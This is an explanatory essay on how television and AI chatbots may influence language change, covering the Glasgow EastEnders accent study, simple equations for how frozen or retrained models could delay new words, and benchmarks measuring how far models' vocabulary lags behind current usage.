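The first column compares favorable positions, such as the end of a word for "th" ("tooth"), with other positions. Engagement means, for example, that *EastEnders* was someone's favorite program or included their favorite character. The conditions use different scales, so the largest number in a row doesn't necessarily belong to the most important factor. *Bridging the gap(s)* (Stuart-Smith, 2017), a later account of the project, ranks the sound's position in the word as the strongest factor, followed by local social practices, engagement with *EastEnders*, and contact with people in England.

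Merely watching the program made no difference to the adolescents' accents. They watched about three hours of television a day, and those who watched more did not use the London sounds more. The University of Glasgow's *Watching television can be a factor in accent change* (2013) emphasizes that television affected only viewers who were emotionally involved with the characters, and that contact with other young people had a much stronger effect.

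The adolescents don't seem to have been copying the actors. When the researchers asked some of the boys to repeat words in the accent of an *EastEnders* star, they couldn't reproduce it systematically. Fans of the program didn't like London speech more than other people did. In 18 recorded conversations, nobody used a catchphrase from television, and 13 of the 36 adolescents never mentioned television at all. The adolescents also used the London consonants more often than the characters did, and their vowels weren't linked to the program.

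Stuart-Smith argues that viewers filter what they hear through the speech they already know. People had occasionally noticed the London consonants in Glasgow since the 1950s, and by the 1980s these sounds had come to suggest tough, streetwise youth. When a character on screen used one with a similar meaning, a Glaswegian viewer absorbed in the story might become slightly more likely to use it too. In the equation for the S-shaped curve, this would raise b, the strength of copying between people, more than a, the pressure from outside. Television would matter only where people were already hearing the new form from one another.

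This is still a correlation in a small sample. The same kind of teenager might like *EastEnders* and say "fink" without either causing the other, although the team found no link between the adolescents' social groups and their taste in television. Such results can also be fragile. A third London sound, the "v" in "bruvver", seemed to go with engagement with television until the researchers left out one boy who used the sound far more than anyone else. Trudgill also points out that Australians have started turning "l" into a vowel, presumably without London's influence, so Glaswegians might have done so on their own.

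If the link is causal, television sped up a change. Only a few results suggest that it might have slowed one. In the 2007 analysis, adolescents who watched *Coronation Street*, a soap opera set in the north of England, were somewhat less likely to say "f" for "th" in conversation. But the analysis compared so many programs and habits that one link of that size could easily be due to chance.

### Television and national standards

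Outside the English-speaking world, linguists have been much more willing to credit broadcasting with spreading a standard language. *The view from the couch* gives examples from Germany, Denmark and Japan, where the standard and the local dialects can differ much more than in the United States. Italy is another common example. The journalist Christopher Hitchens wrote in 1997 that national broadcasting had helped erode Piedmontese, the regional language of Turin. Chambers answers that Piedmontese was already well into decline before the networks existed.

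The direct evidence is mixed. Two studies in Brazil found that people who watched more television, or were more engaged with it, used more of the standard grammar. A 1990 study of dialect speakers in Italy found no such link. In Uruguay, Portuguese speakers near the border told a researcher that they modeled their speech on Brazilian television, but the researcher found no correlation between what they watched and how they spoke.

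The dialect of Kagoshima, a city in the far south of Japan, has two tone patterns, with the high tone on either the second-last or the last syllable of a word. Older speakers say *bu-ra-ZI-ru* for "Brazil" and *doo-na-TU* for "doughnut", while younger ones say *bu-ra-zi-RU* and *doo-NA-tu*. Younger speakers still use both patterns but have changed which words take which, so that the split now matches a distinction in Tokyo Japanese. The linguist who described the change attributed it to television, mainly because the neighboring dialects have quite different tones and could hardly have been the source. But nobody had checked whether the young people who watched the most television had changed the most. People there may also have heard Tokyo Japanese from visitors, since the city was popular with honeymooners in the 1970s and became much easier to reach in the 1980s, when a highway through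 the mountains was completed.

None of this evidence comes close to showing that television caused a national standard to spread. Schooling and migration increased over the same decades, and most accounts that list television as a cause list them too. A stronger test would compare similar towns that received television at different times.

Even if television caused the change, it made people more alike by replacing their dialects quickly. Nor does television necessarily favor the established standard. Young people in Kagoshima and on the northern island of Hokkaido have also adopted a flatter pitch across whole sentences, which is typical of young people in Tokyo rather than of the standard language. If they learned it from television, television was spreading an innovation.

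### From television to chatbots

The debate has since moved to social media. Ilbury (2025), in *Social media and Sociolinguistic Change*, considers the evidence inconclusive but argues that people now spend so much of their lives online that dismissing the media as irrelevant, as Trudgill did in 2014, is untenable. Dismissing chatbots is even harder to defend, because Trudgill's main objection to television doesn't apply to them.

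"You don't really talk back to your TV," the linguist Bailey says in the Los Angeles Times article *U.S. Drifting Apart, in So Many Words*. People do talk back to chatbots, and experiments have found that they copy a chatbot's words. If speakers influence each other through conversation, chatbots should influence their users more than television did, perhaps in grammar as well as vocabulary. Whether that stronger influence slows or speeds up change still depends on which words the model uses, such as "PCOS" or "PMOS". Conversation may not be enough, though. The Glaswegian teenagers took up sounds that suggested toughness to their friends, and teenagers seem unlikely to copy a customer service chatbot for that reason.

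People in conversation also adjust to each other's language, but chatbot users have little need to, because current models understand slang, dialect words and bad spelling. The model does much of the adjusting. If a woman writes "PMOS", the new name for PCOS, the model will probably use that name for the rest of the chat, unless it reads it as a typing error. This should weaken any slowing effect among people who already use the new form. But the model's parameters stay fixed, so it may well go back to "PCOS" with the next person who describes the same symptoms, whereas a friend who learned the new name from her would go on using it with other people. The model therefore remains close to a committed source across its users, even when it adjusts to each of them.

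The clearest reason to expect more uniformity from chatbots than from television is that the language comes from fewer sources. Britain had few television channels in the 1980s, but they broadcast a wide range of voices, including London villains, northern shopkeepers and Scottish comedians. The producers of *EastEnders* told the Glasgow team that they gave no instructions about pronunciation, so actors could use the speech of their own time in each new episode. A handful of chatbots now answer people in most countries, and each has a default style that stays much the same until its developer changes it. These models could slow the replacement of an older word if they all tend to use it, but if their training cutoffs differ, some will tend to use the old word and others the new one.

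Television helped spread new words because millions of people watched the same program and then talked about it. Luc learned "punk'd" this way without ever seeing the show. Chatbots mostly lack this advantage. Two people who ask a chatbot about their symptoms read separate answers in private, so they have no joke or catchphrase to share. Any influence the chatbot has on them will probably come through ordinary words, which they're less likely to notice.

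## Mathematical models of a population that shares one fixed source

If chatbots keep using an older word, they could delay its replacement or stop the newer word from spreading to everyone. A short equation is enough to work out when each would happen.

### One new word and one frozen model

Suppose that a share x of people use a new variant, such as "PMOS", and everyone else uses the old one. People copy the new variant from each other at a rate s, as in the equation for the S-shaped curve when there is no outside pressure. They also all use a frozen model that never produces the new variant. Each year the model leads a fraction m of the people who had switched to go back. Then

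dx/dt = s·x(1 − x) − m·x.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that s is 0.5 a year and m is 0.1 a year. While the new variant is rare, 1 − x is close to 1, so the variant grows at a rate of about s − m = 0.4 a year instead of 0.5. It takes about 12 years to rise from 1% to 50%, compared with about 9 without the language model.

Up to this point the model has only delayed the variant's spread. But the variant then stalls at 80%, because the number of people who adopt it each year now equals the number who go back. In general it stalls at a share of 1 − m/s. If m is at least as large as s, it never spreads.

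The same pull limits a slow change much more than a fast one. With m = 0.02, a variant with s = 0.5 would still reach 96%. Ghanbarnejad and colleagues estimated a copying rate of 0.099 for the new spellings of Russian names, which would therefore stall at about 80%. "Spilled", with a rate of 0.030, would stall at about a third (ignoring the slight outside pressure in its favor). Frozen models might therefore barely affect a fashionable new word but stop a gradual change in spelling or grammar that hardly anyone notices.

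### Retraining the model

Of course, a change like "spilled" takes more than a century, and nobody will use the same model for that long. Suppose instead that developers keep retraining the model, so that its output always matches the way people wrote τ (tau) years ago. The model now pulls people toward that earlier share, not toward zero:

dx/dt = s·x(1 − x) + m·(x(t − τ) − x(t)).

The early growth rate r is the solution of r = s − m(1 − e^(−rτ)). The table gives the results for s = 0.5 and m = 0.1.

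| Model that people use | Early growth per year | Years from 1% to 50% | Final share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 9.2 | 100% |
| Retrained, one year behind | 0.46 | 10.0 | 100% |
| Retrained, five years behind | 0.41 | 11.5 | 100% |
| Frozen | 0.40 | 12.2 | 80% |

Early in a change, a model that is five years behind slows adoption of the new variant almost as much as a frozen one, because hardly anyone used the variant five years ago. As more people switch, the gap between current usage and a frozen model's output widens, so the frozen model opposes the change most strongly when few people have yet to switch. A retrained model is behind by at most the change of the past τ years. As the change slows, this gap closes, the model's opposing effect fades, and copying among people completes the change.

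This holds however strong the pull is. With m = 0.6, which is larger than s, a frozen model would keep the new variant from spreading, but a model one year behind would let it grow at a rate of about 0.33 a year. The growth rate is always at least s/(1 + mτ), so a retrained model of this kind can only delay a change.

Actual retraining is less smooth, because a model stays fixed until a new version replaces it. This matters little if versions are a few months apart. It matters more that training text goes back decades. If a model gave equal weight to everything written in the past 20 years, the variant's early growth would be 0.41 a year, about the same as with a model exactly five years behind, even if the newest text was from yesterday. A model with a recent cutoff can therefore still have a long lag, which researchers have to measure from what the model writes.

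### Shared and personalized models

In this example everyone is alike and has only two words to choose from. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, model a group of authors who differ. Each author has a style, meaning how often they use each of a set of linguistic features, such as certain words or constructions. The language model has a style of its own. After each round of writing with the model, author i's style p becomes

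p_i(t + 1) = (1 − α_i)·p_i(t) + α_i·[(1 − λ_i)·r_i + λ_i·q(t)].

Here q is the model's style and r_i is the style the author would prefer. The number α_i measures how quickly the author adapts, and λ_i measures how much the model influences the author, from 0 for someone who ignores it to 1 for someone who ends up writing exactly like it.

Thejaswi and colleagues compare three versions of their mathematical model. In the simplest, everyone shares a language model whose style never changes. In the second, developers retrain the shared language model on what the writers produce, so its new style is β times its old style plus 1 − β times the writers' average style. In the third, each writer has a personalized language model. It learns in the same way, except that a share ρ (rho) of the new material comes from that writer and the rest from the whole group.

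In all three cases the authors' styles settle. The table shows where they settle when every author has λ = 0.5 and α = 0.25, with β = 0.25 and ρ = 2/3. The last column gives the number of rounds after which every author is sure to be within 0.01 of their final style, on a scale where two styles with nothing in common are 2 apart.

| Model | Author's final style | Difference between authors that remains | Rounds |
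|---|---|---|---|
| Shared, fixed | half own preference, half the model's style | 50% | 22 |
| Shared, retrained | half own preference, half the group's average preference | 50% | 57 |
| Personalized | three-quarters own preference, one-quarter the group's average preference | 75% | 57 |

In general, the fixed model needs at most ln(2/ε)/α rounds to bring everyone within a distance ε, where α is the slowest adapter's value. For the other two models, the maximum is ln(2/ε) divided by the product of (1 − β) and the smallest value of α(1 − λ) in the group. These are worst-case limits, so the group may get that close sooner.

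Retraining a shared model changes what authors converge on, but it doesn't preserve their variety. If the model influences all authors equally, its original style disappears completely, but any two authors still end up as close together as they would with a fixed model. If it influences some authors more than others, retraining can leave less variety than a fixed model would. Thejaswi and colleagues simulated 100 authors with ten features and found the least variety with the retrained shared model, more with the fixed one and the most with personalized ones. A likely reason is that a retrained model's style is near the middle of the group, so the authors it influences most end up close to everyone else. A fixed model's style may be further from the middle.

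Personalization made a large difference in these simulations. A measure of the group's variety fell from about 0.175 to 0.057 when the models learned only from the group as a whole, but only to 0.171 when each model learned only from its own user. This gives some support to Trott's idea that language could splinter into personal styles, although the simulated writers keep the styles they already preferred and don't develop stranger ones.

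The paper also lets authors choose how far to give in to a fixed model. Writing like the model makes a text easier to read, but it costs authors some of their own voice and makes them harder to tell apart. Each author counts the value of standing out to themselves, but not the value that their distinctiveness has for others, who stand out less when everyone else sounds like the model. Suppose the benefit of legibility has a weight of 3 and the other two considerations have a weight of 1. Each author then chooses λ = 2/3, although as a group they would be better off at 1/2, and the group ends up with less than half the variety that would suit it best. (This assumes that the authors' quirks are unrelated to one another.)

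These results are about variety. The framework can't be used to test whether models slow language change, because each author's preference r_i is fixed and authors never learn from each other, from books or from anyone else. Their styles would stop changing even if they all ignored the model.

The analysis can be extended by letting everyone's preferences drift steadily in the same direction, with the values in the table. With the fixed model, authors' styles move only half as fast as their preferences and fall further and further behind. With the retrained shared model, styles soon move as fast as preferences, but about eight rounds behind them, compared with four rounds without any model. As in the example with two words, regular retraining turns a lasting slowdown into a delay. But it does not prevent the loss of variety, so a community's style could keep changing as fast as its preferences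 while its members sound more and more alike.

### People who never use the model

A chatbot can also influence people who never use it, because they talk to people who do. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a voter model, a simulation in which people repeatedly copy a randomly chosen neighbor. The model has 2,000 speakers, each with about six neighbors. Most neighbors live close by, but about one in ten is a random speaker from elsewhere.

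At the start, 10% of speakers use one variant of a word and 90% use the other. In each round, every speaker updates about once. They nearly always copy a neighbor, but in one update out of 200 they pick a variant at random, with a 10% chance of picking the rarer one. These random choices keep either variant from disappearing permanently. After 100 rounds, Yakura and colleagues add a committed source that always uses the rarer variant. The source becomes an extra neighbor for 0.5%, 2%, 5% or 10% of speakers, and the simulation runs for another 300 rounds. For comparison, they also run the simulation with a single committed speaker who has only the usual six neighbors.

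The hub made the rarer variant far more common than the single committed speaker did, and it became more common even among speakers with no link to the hub. A rough calculation that ignores who knows whom explains why. Let f be the share of speakers linked to the hub. The hub is one of about seven neighbors for each of them, so its average pull on the population is h ≈ f/7 per round. The habit of picking at random pulls the variant back toward 10% with a strength of ε = 0.005. The variant's share then settles at

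(h + 0.1ε)/(h + ε).

With only 2% of speakers linked to the hub, this is about 43% overall, about 51% among the linked speakers and about 42% among the rest. Direct contact with the hub makes little difference in the long run because the variant has plenty of time to spread from neighbor to neighbor.

This effect is smaller when speakers pick at random more often. If they did so in one update out of 20 instead of one out of 200, the same hub would raise the variant's share to only 15%. The simulation is an illustration, and its rounds don't correspond to any particular number of months or years.

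The hub in this simulation also promotes a rare form, as early ChatGPT did with "delve". A hub that always used the common form would instead cut the rare one from 10% to about 6% if it reached 2% of speakers. But neither form has an advantage of its own, as a successful new word does, so the simulation can't show how much longer such a word would take to spread.

People also use several chatbots, which may not agree. The review *Opinion dynamics* (2025) describes voter models with committed sources on both sides. Once there are enough committed sources, most other people end up supporting the side with more of them. If this carried over to chatbots, a new word's chance of spreading would depend on how many people use models that already produce it. That number can change quickly, since people can switch models. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes this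 as a second kind of selection, in which people's preferences shape how AI systems evolve.

### Rare forms and retraining on model output

Retraining prevents a block in the two-word example only because the model reproduces usage faithfully. If 10% of people used the new word a year ago, the model uses it 10% of the time. Vanmassenhove (2025) argues in *Losing our Tail, Again* that language models, because they learn which words are likely to come next, instead tend to produce common forms even more often than their training text does and to lose rare ones. In earlier experiments by Vanmassenhove and colleagues, translation systems turned the English "president" into the masculine French *président* disproportionately often, at the expense of the feminine *présidente*, and never produced the plural *présidentes*.

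*Losing our Tail, Again* is a position paper that relies partly on evidence from translation systems older than today's chatbots. Vanmassenhove accepts that future designs may reduce the problem and that other researchers might welcome some of this flattening as standardization. People also simplify a language as they learn it and pass it on. But Vanmassenhove argues that human learning produces regular patterns that speakers can use to say new things, and that the vocabularies of thriving languages keep growing. One estimate, based on digitized books, is that English gained about 8,500 words a year.

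The argument is mainly about the loss of variety, but it also matters for the pace of change, because every new word starts out rare. In an extreme case, a model always uses whichever variant was more common a year ago. Until the new word passes 50%, this model behaves like a frozen one. With s = 0.5 and m = 0.1, the word passes 50% on its way to 80%, and a year later the model switches to the new word and speeds up the rest of the change. With m = 0.3, the word stalls at 40%, so the model never switches, no matter how often developers retrain it. A faithful model with the same pull would only have delayed the word. How a model treats minority forms therefore matters as much as its cutoff date.

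Models also increasingly learn from text that earlier models wrote. For a faithful model, this would increase the lag behind people's usage, but the model would still catch up eventually. If half of each new version's training text came from the previous version, the model would on average be one version further behind. If 90% did, it would be nine versions further behind.

If each version also exaggerates the majority, the errors build up. Suppose training squares a word's odds. A word that makes up 40% of uses in the training text has odds of 2 to 3, which become 4 to 9, or 31%, in the first version's output. If each later version learned only from the one before, the word would fall to 16% in the second version and less than 4% in the third. Researchers call the general problem model collapse, and Vanmassenhove cites experiments in which rare events disappeared first.

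Developers train each version on fresh human text as well as the previous version's output, and the human text should keep pulling the model back toward real usage. Yakura and colleagues doubt that this protection is as good as it seems, because people have begun to use words typical of the models even in unscripted speech, so human language is no longer independent of the models. In the two-word example, this influence isn't enough by itself to block a change, since the equation already accounts for it. But it means that developers can't correct a model's language patterns just by filtering out machine-written text.

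### Measuring the pull

Some of the numbers in these models can be estimated from real data. In *Statistical physics of language change inferred from time evolving maps*, Burridge and Vaux (2026) used a survey with nearly 100,000 responses to fit a similar equation to six everyday word choices among Americans born between 1950 and 2000. Their equation includes a bias toward a variant, which corresponds to s, and a pull toward the usage of people who move in from elsewhere, which is similar to the pull of a retrained model. About 6% of Americans moved to another county each year in this period. That much migration alone would have largely wiped out the region in the Northeast where people say "sneakers" instead of "tennis shoes".

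According to Burridge and Vaux, the region survived because people prefer whichever word is more common around them. They estimate the strength of this preference at about 0.2 a year for most of the words and decades they studied. This conformity creates a tipping point, since a rare word has to overcome the preference for the common one. In the Los Angeles area, "roly poly" replaced "pill bug" and "potato bug" as the name for a woodlouse. With the bias they estimate there, and ignoring migration, a new word would have to reach 30% before it could grow on its own.

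Burridge and Vaux didn't model chatbots, but a frozen one is easy to add to their equation. With m = 0.03, the tipping point for such a word rises from 30% to 43%, and its use never exceeds 87%. With m = 0.05, the word would die out even if everyone already used it. Without conformity, a word with the same bias would stay in use at more than a third. If people conform this strongly, a weak pull from a frozen model could have large effects.

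Even the bias, s, is hard to estimate. The population of Los Angeles County grew from 2.7 million to 7 million between 1940 and 1970, and newcomers may have brought "roly poly" with them, in which case the estimated bias is too high. The bias may also change over time. *Statistical field theory for dialectology* (2025) discusses the idea of linguistic momentum, in which speakers notice that young people use a form more than older people do and follow the trend. That would increase s once a change was visibly under way, making the change harder for a language model to stop.

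Still, equations fitted to data from the years before chatbots could help estimate how usage would have changed without them. Burridge and Vaux tested their forecasts against what people born later said. Accounting for recent biases improved forecasts about ten years ahead, or at least didn't make them worse.

Researchers know least about m, the number that matters most. It combines how many people use a model for a given kind of language, how often the variant comes up, how likely each encounter is to change what someone says, and how long the effect lasts. It could be negative for a word that people avoid because it sounds like AI. Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment in which people copied a chatbot's words, but it lasted only one session, so it can't provide a yearly rate.

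As a made-up example, suppose that half of a community asks chatbots about health, and that each of these people reads the old name of a condition ten times a year in the answers. If each reading has a 1% chance of making someone who had adopted the new name go back to the old one for good, m is about 0.05, enough to stop a change as slow as "spilled" completely. If the chance is 0.1%, m is 0.005, and the same change would get past 80%. Nobody has followed chatbot users for long enough to say which chance is closer to the truth.

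## How far models lag behind current vocabulary

How much a language model could delay a new word depends on how far the model's vocabulary lags behind current usage. The knowledge cutoff is only a rough measure of this lag. A model may have learned very little about a word that appeared shortly before its cutoff, and it may be able to explain a word it never uses.

Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) showed early on, in *Mind the Gap*, that fixed models grow outdated. For each of three collections of news articles or scientific abstracts, they trained one model on text up to September 2017 and another on an equal amount of text that ran through 2019. They tested both on texts from 2018 and 2019, using perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among at each step. The older model's perplexity was 6% to 16% higher, and the gap was wider for later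 texts. Making the model larger didn't help. In one of the news collections, perplexity was 110 for words that were new or newly common, compared with 22 for all words. Many of these words were names, such as "Novichok" and "Ardern", so the decline in performance reflects changing events as well as changing language.

### A test with dated Korean words

*KoAGE* (Kim, Jeon and Lee, 2026) tests models on 4,271 Korean neologisms. About 70% come from books and yearly reports on new words, and the rest from sources such as newspapers, blogs and video comments. Korean neologisms are a demanding test because people readily build words out of single syllables. For example, *gapbunssa*, which means a sudden awkward silence, takes one syllable from each of three words. Unlike earlier tests of this kind, *KoAGE* gives every word a year of first known use and separates each model's results for words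 from before and after its training cutoff. For words that dictionary makers had also dated, the two dates were within a year of each other 90% of the time.

Kim and colleagues asked 21 models, with training cutoffs from 2021 to 2026, to define words that first appeared in 2020 or later. Another model graded the answers, and a human rater agreed with it 89% of the time on whether a definition was fully correct. The 13 proprietary models, which companies offer only as a service, defined 34.7% of the words that appeared before their cutoffs and 11.1% of those that appeared after. The eight open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, defined 11.1% and 1.1%.

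The drop starts well before the cutoff. In a closer comparison of five models, each could define only 13% to 30% of the words from its own cutoff year. The table shows how often some of the models correctly defined words that Kim and colleagues collected from the web, by the year each word first appeared.

| Model | Cutoff | 2020 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 37% | 17% | 8% | 3% | 4% |
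| GPT-5 | September 2024 | 65% | 35% | 28% | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | January 2025 | 75% | 67% | 62% | 35% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | January 2026 | 58% | 32% | 30% | 26% | 16% |
| GPT-5.6 sol | February 2026 | 69% | 56% | 57% | 42% | 26% |

GPT-5 defined 24% of the words from 2026, although its training text ended more than a year earlier. Unless the dates are wrong, it must have worked out most of these from their parts. Some Korean neologisms, such as "highball tribe", are easy to guess this way. GPT-5.6 sol did hardly any better on the same words, even though its training text runs into 2026. It defined 42% of the words from 2025, compared with GPT-5's 23%, but this was still far below its 69% for words from 2020. The comparison is rough, because models also differ in how well they guess. Still, it suggests that a model learns little about most words in their first few months,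 and that a word may need several years of use before models can define it as well as they ever will.

Models lag partly because new words are rare. In the collection that Kim and colleagues searched, a typical word less than two years old appeared in six documents, and a typical word at least five years old appeared in 14. Models did better on words with more mentions. Among words with the same number of mentions, they also did better on older ones, by about 3.5 percentage points per year of age.

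*KoNeoBench* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also suggests that models lag because new words are rare. It tested nine models on 1,785 words that had appeared in Korean online news since 2020. Most of the models came out after most of the words, yet they did poorly on many tasks, and their definitions were worse for newer words. Even the best model, GPT-5.4, chose the right new word for a sentence only 66% of the time. When models chose wrongly, they usually picked another plausible word.

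Rarity should be an even bigger obstacle for a new name like "PMOS", because decades of text use the old one. Even if everyone had switched a year before the training cutoff, the new name would make up only 5% of the mentions in training text that covered 20 years evenly. A model might still learn from a few announcements that the name has changed, but it wouldn't necessarily use the new one.

Models pick up meanings quickly when they see a word in use. With one example sentence, the proprietary models in the KoAGE test correctly defined 31.2% of the words that emerged after their training cutoffs, up from 11.1% without one. When they only had to choose which of four words belonged in a sentence, they were right 83.3% of the time. Similarly, people learn much of their vocabulary from context, without a definition.

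### Nominal and effective cutoffs

Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, distinguish a model's nominal cutoff, the date its developer announces, from its effective cutoff, the date of the text it matches best. They collected monthly versions of 5,000 frequently edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023 and checked which month's versions each model predicted best. RedPajama, an open model whose training text included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, predicted versions from 2019 best.

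The lag came from the training text. New snapshots of the web contain many old pages, including outdated copies of Wikipedia articles on other sites. Developers use software to remove duplicates, but it misses copies that differ slightly, so old versions pile up and can outnumber the current one. The lag isn't inevitable, though, since three models trained on a collection that repeated a March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times had an effective cutoff of that month.

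A grammar test dates some of the same models very differently. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 models the start of a sentence, such as "In 2022 there", and varied the year. It looked for the first year for which the model was more likely to continue with "is", "are" or "will" than with "was" or "were". On average, this year was ten months away from the model's cutoff. A version of the test that also named a month dated RedPajama to January 2023, five months before its cutoff, while the Wikipedia method dated it to June 2019.

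A model can therefore be four years out of date in one respect and five months in another. A likely explanation is that text from 2015 seldom mentions 2022, so old text has little effect on which tense the model uses after "In 2022 there". But old text contains many outdated names and words, which compete directly with the new ones. The Wikipedia result is probably the better guide for vocabulary.

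Developers may have more control over this lag than the amount of old text in the training data suggests. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested OLMo2, an open model trained first on a large amount of web text and then on a smaller amount of selected text. The year implied by the model's verb tenses moved from 2021 or 2022 to 2023 or 2024 after the second stage. Adding recent text late in training might also make a model adopt new words faster, but the researchers tested only tense.

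Models also know less about recent events than their cutoffs imply. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025 and looked for sudden drops in accuracy. Grok 4 answered well until late 2024, in line with its declared cutoff. Claude Sonnet 4 had a cutoff of January 2025, but its accuracy dropped in February 2023 and again in December 2024. The accuracy of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b dropped in September 2023, ten months before its declared cutoff. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that some of the earlier drops mark the end of one stage of training, after which less text was added.

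Anthropic gives two dates for some models. It considers Claude Haiku 4.5's knowledge reliable up to the cutoff of February 2025, but according to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, the model's training text runs to July 2025.

In *Is Your LLM Outdated?*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024) call a similar tendency "nostalgia bias". They found that models predicted BBC news articles less well the closer the articles were to the model's release date. But they counted the months between the end of a model's training text and its release as part of the model's past, so the training cutoff may explain part of the decline.

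### Understanding a word and choosing to use it

What matters most for language change is which word a model uses when it has a choice, and these tests don't measure that. Even in the multiple-choice test by Kim and colleagues, the near-synonyms of the new word didn't fit the sentence, so no model had to choose between a new word and an equally good old one.

*CNEO-BENCH* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 models on 4,759 Chinese internet expressions, found that a model can understand a word without being able to handle its form. The best model, Kimi-K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, correctly defined 67.74% of the expressions, compared with 50.89% for GPT-5.1 and less than 40% for most of the others. The paper didn't split these results by training cutoff, so it's unclear how much of the failure is due to lag. A model may instead have been trained on too little Chinese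 slang of any age.

Many of the expressions disguise an ordinary phrase. For example, people write "886" because the digits sound like "bye-bye" in Mandarin. Zhao and colleagues asked models to define such expressions and, in a separate task, to give the original phrase, with an example sentence to help. When the disguise used similar-sounding characters, five representative models failed to give the original phrase for 24% to 54% of the expressions each could define. Usually they gave another phrase with a similar meaning. Kimi-K2.5 correctly explained one expression as a disguise for "lose one's wits", but when asked for the original phrase, it gave a word for dementia.

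This gap is the opposite of one that would slow a change, because the models failed to produce the established phrase. But it shows that a test of definitions can't replace a test of use. Examples also helped here. Of the 1,058 expressions that three leading models had all failed to define, the models defined 37% to 50% when given one example sentence and 53% to 67% when given three.

Kim and colleagues came closer to testing unprompted use by studying how models coin words. They first took real neologisms that the models couldn't define and gave single models the parts. The proprietary models produced the same word as Korean speakers 37% of the time. More often, a model combined the parts in the same general way, such as compounding or blending, but produced a different word.

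They then had four copies of a model talk to each other in a simulated community like the one where a real neologism had arisen. Without further help, the copies settled on a new name in only 8% to 24% of conversations. Detailed characters and a realistic social setting raised this to between 38% and 84%, and adding a sentence listing ways to form Korean words raised it to about 90%. About a third of the resulting names were abbreviations, twice the share among the words people had coined for the same things. With only 25 scenarios, the exact figures are uncertain, but these models could clearly coin words and seldom did so unless the instructions encouraged it.

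Language models may also coin words that people don't want. *How do Language Models Generate Slang* (2025) compares human slang with slang from GPT-4o and Llama. Definitions of the human slang include words such as "guy", "bad" and "dude", while definitions of GPT-4o's slang include "unexpected", "laughter" and "creativity".

Telling a model the date probably won't update its vocabulary. In the experiments on verb tense, stating a year changed the model's answer about the current year in 94.6% of cases, but it changed the year implied by the model's tenses in only 1.7%. Further training on text with altered years also mostly failed to change the tenses. Word choice could behave differently from tense. Users can also tell a model to use a particular word, but most people who want help with an email won't list the words that have changed since the model's cutoff.

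A direct test would be fairly easy. Researchers could describe the symptoms of PCOS to a model several hundred times without naming the condition, and count how often it answers with the new name, PMOS. Repeating this with other terms that changed at known dates, and with models that have different training cutoffs, would show how many years a model's usage is behind people's. The equations for retrained models require this lag, and none of the tests of definitions measures it.

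### Outdated code

Programming is a promising place to measure lag because developers announce exactly when one function replaces another. For example, pandas, a widely used Python library for working with tables, removed its "append" method in April 2023 in favor of "concat". Researchers could count how often models with different training cutoffs still write the old form.

*Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (2026), a related study of bug repair, compares coding agents' fixes for operating system kernel crashes from before January 2025 with their fixes for later ones. The agents' fixes more often nearly matched those of human developers for the earlier crashes. This suggests that the agents relied partly on fixes in their training text, but it doesn't show that they use outdated functions.

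Even a large lag in code might not carry over to ordinary language. A program that calls a removed function fails with an error message that identifies the problem. Someone who accepts an outdated word from a chatbot gets no such warning, and readers will usually understand the word anyway.

### How long models stay in use

Companies now replace their leading models within months. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, found that GPT-4 led its index of model capabilities for about a year after March 2023. The next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. But people often keep using a model after a more capable one appears.

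Claude Fable shows how frequent replacement affects the nominal lag. Fable 5's training text was more than four months old at its release. The lag had grown to seven months by the time Fable 5.1 replaced it and cut the lag to two. The next version, Fable 5.2, kept Fable 5.1's cutoff of June 2026, so a new version doesn't always bring newer text. Anthropic now gives that cutoff for all four of its current models, including the cheapest, Haiku 5.5. By comparison, Haiku 4.5 was more than a year and a half behind when Fable 5.1 came out, measured from its reliable cutoff.

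Some old models remain available much longer. In mid-2026 Anthropic's list of Claude models still included Opus 3, whose training text ends in August 2023. Kim and colleagues could still test GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose training text ends in September 2021, through OpenAI's paid service for developers. A business that has built a product around such a model may see little reason to replace it.

Open-weight models can stay in use indefinitely because their developers can't withdraw copies that people have already downloaded. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) includes experiments on a version of Llama 2 with a cutoff of September 2022, but research use doesn't show that many other people still run it. Usage is hard to count because the models run on private computers, often inside other products. How much a model could slow language change depends on how much of its text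 people read, and they probably read more from a handful of popular chatbots than from all the old models combined.

A new model can also write in a very different style from the one it replaces. *Beyond "AI Language"* (2026) compares word frequencies in text from 2024 and 2026 models, using a statistical method that finds the main ways in which texts differ. The largest difference it found separated the two years' models with only one exception, even though the method had no information about their dates. The 2024 models wrote in a more formal, academic style with many abstract nouns, while the 2026 models used more words such as "because", "real", "not" and "but". The next chatbot may therefore not reinforce the habits people pick up from the current one, which makes it harder for models to preserve a particular way of writing. Models from both years could still use the same outdated name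 for a medical condition.

### How newer usage reaches a model

Web search makes up for much of what models don't know about new words. In the KoAGE experiments, GPT-5.6 sol could define 23% of words from after its cutoff without search and 70% with it. Claude Sonnet 5 improved from 11% to 65%, and the smaller Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite from 15% to 52%. Of the 46 words that were too new for all three models, there were nine that none of them could define even with search.

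But these models were searching for the meaning of a word they had been given. When a model is drafting an email, nothing obvious prompts it to check whether each word is still current. Search should help more with "PMOS", because a question about symptoms may well trigger a search, and recent medical pages are likely to contain the new name. It should help much less with a gradual change in an everyday expression, which nobody would think to look up.

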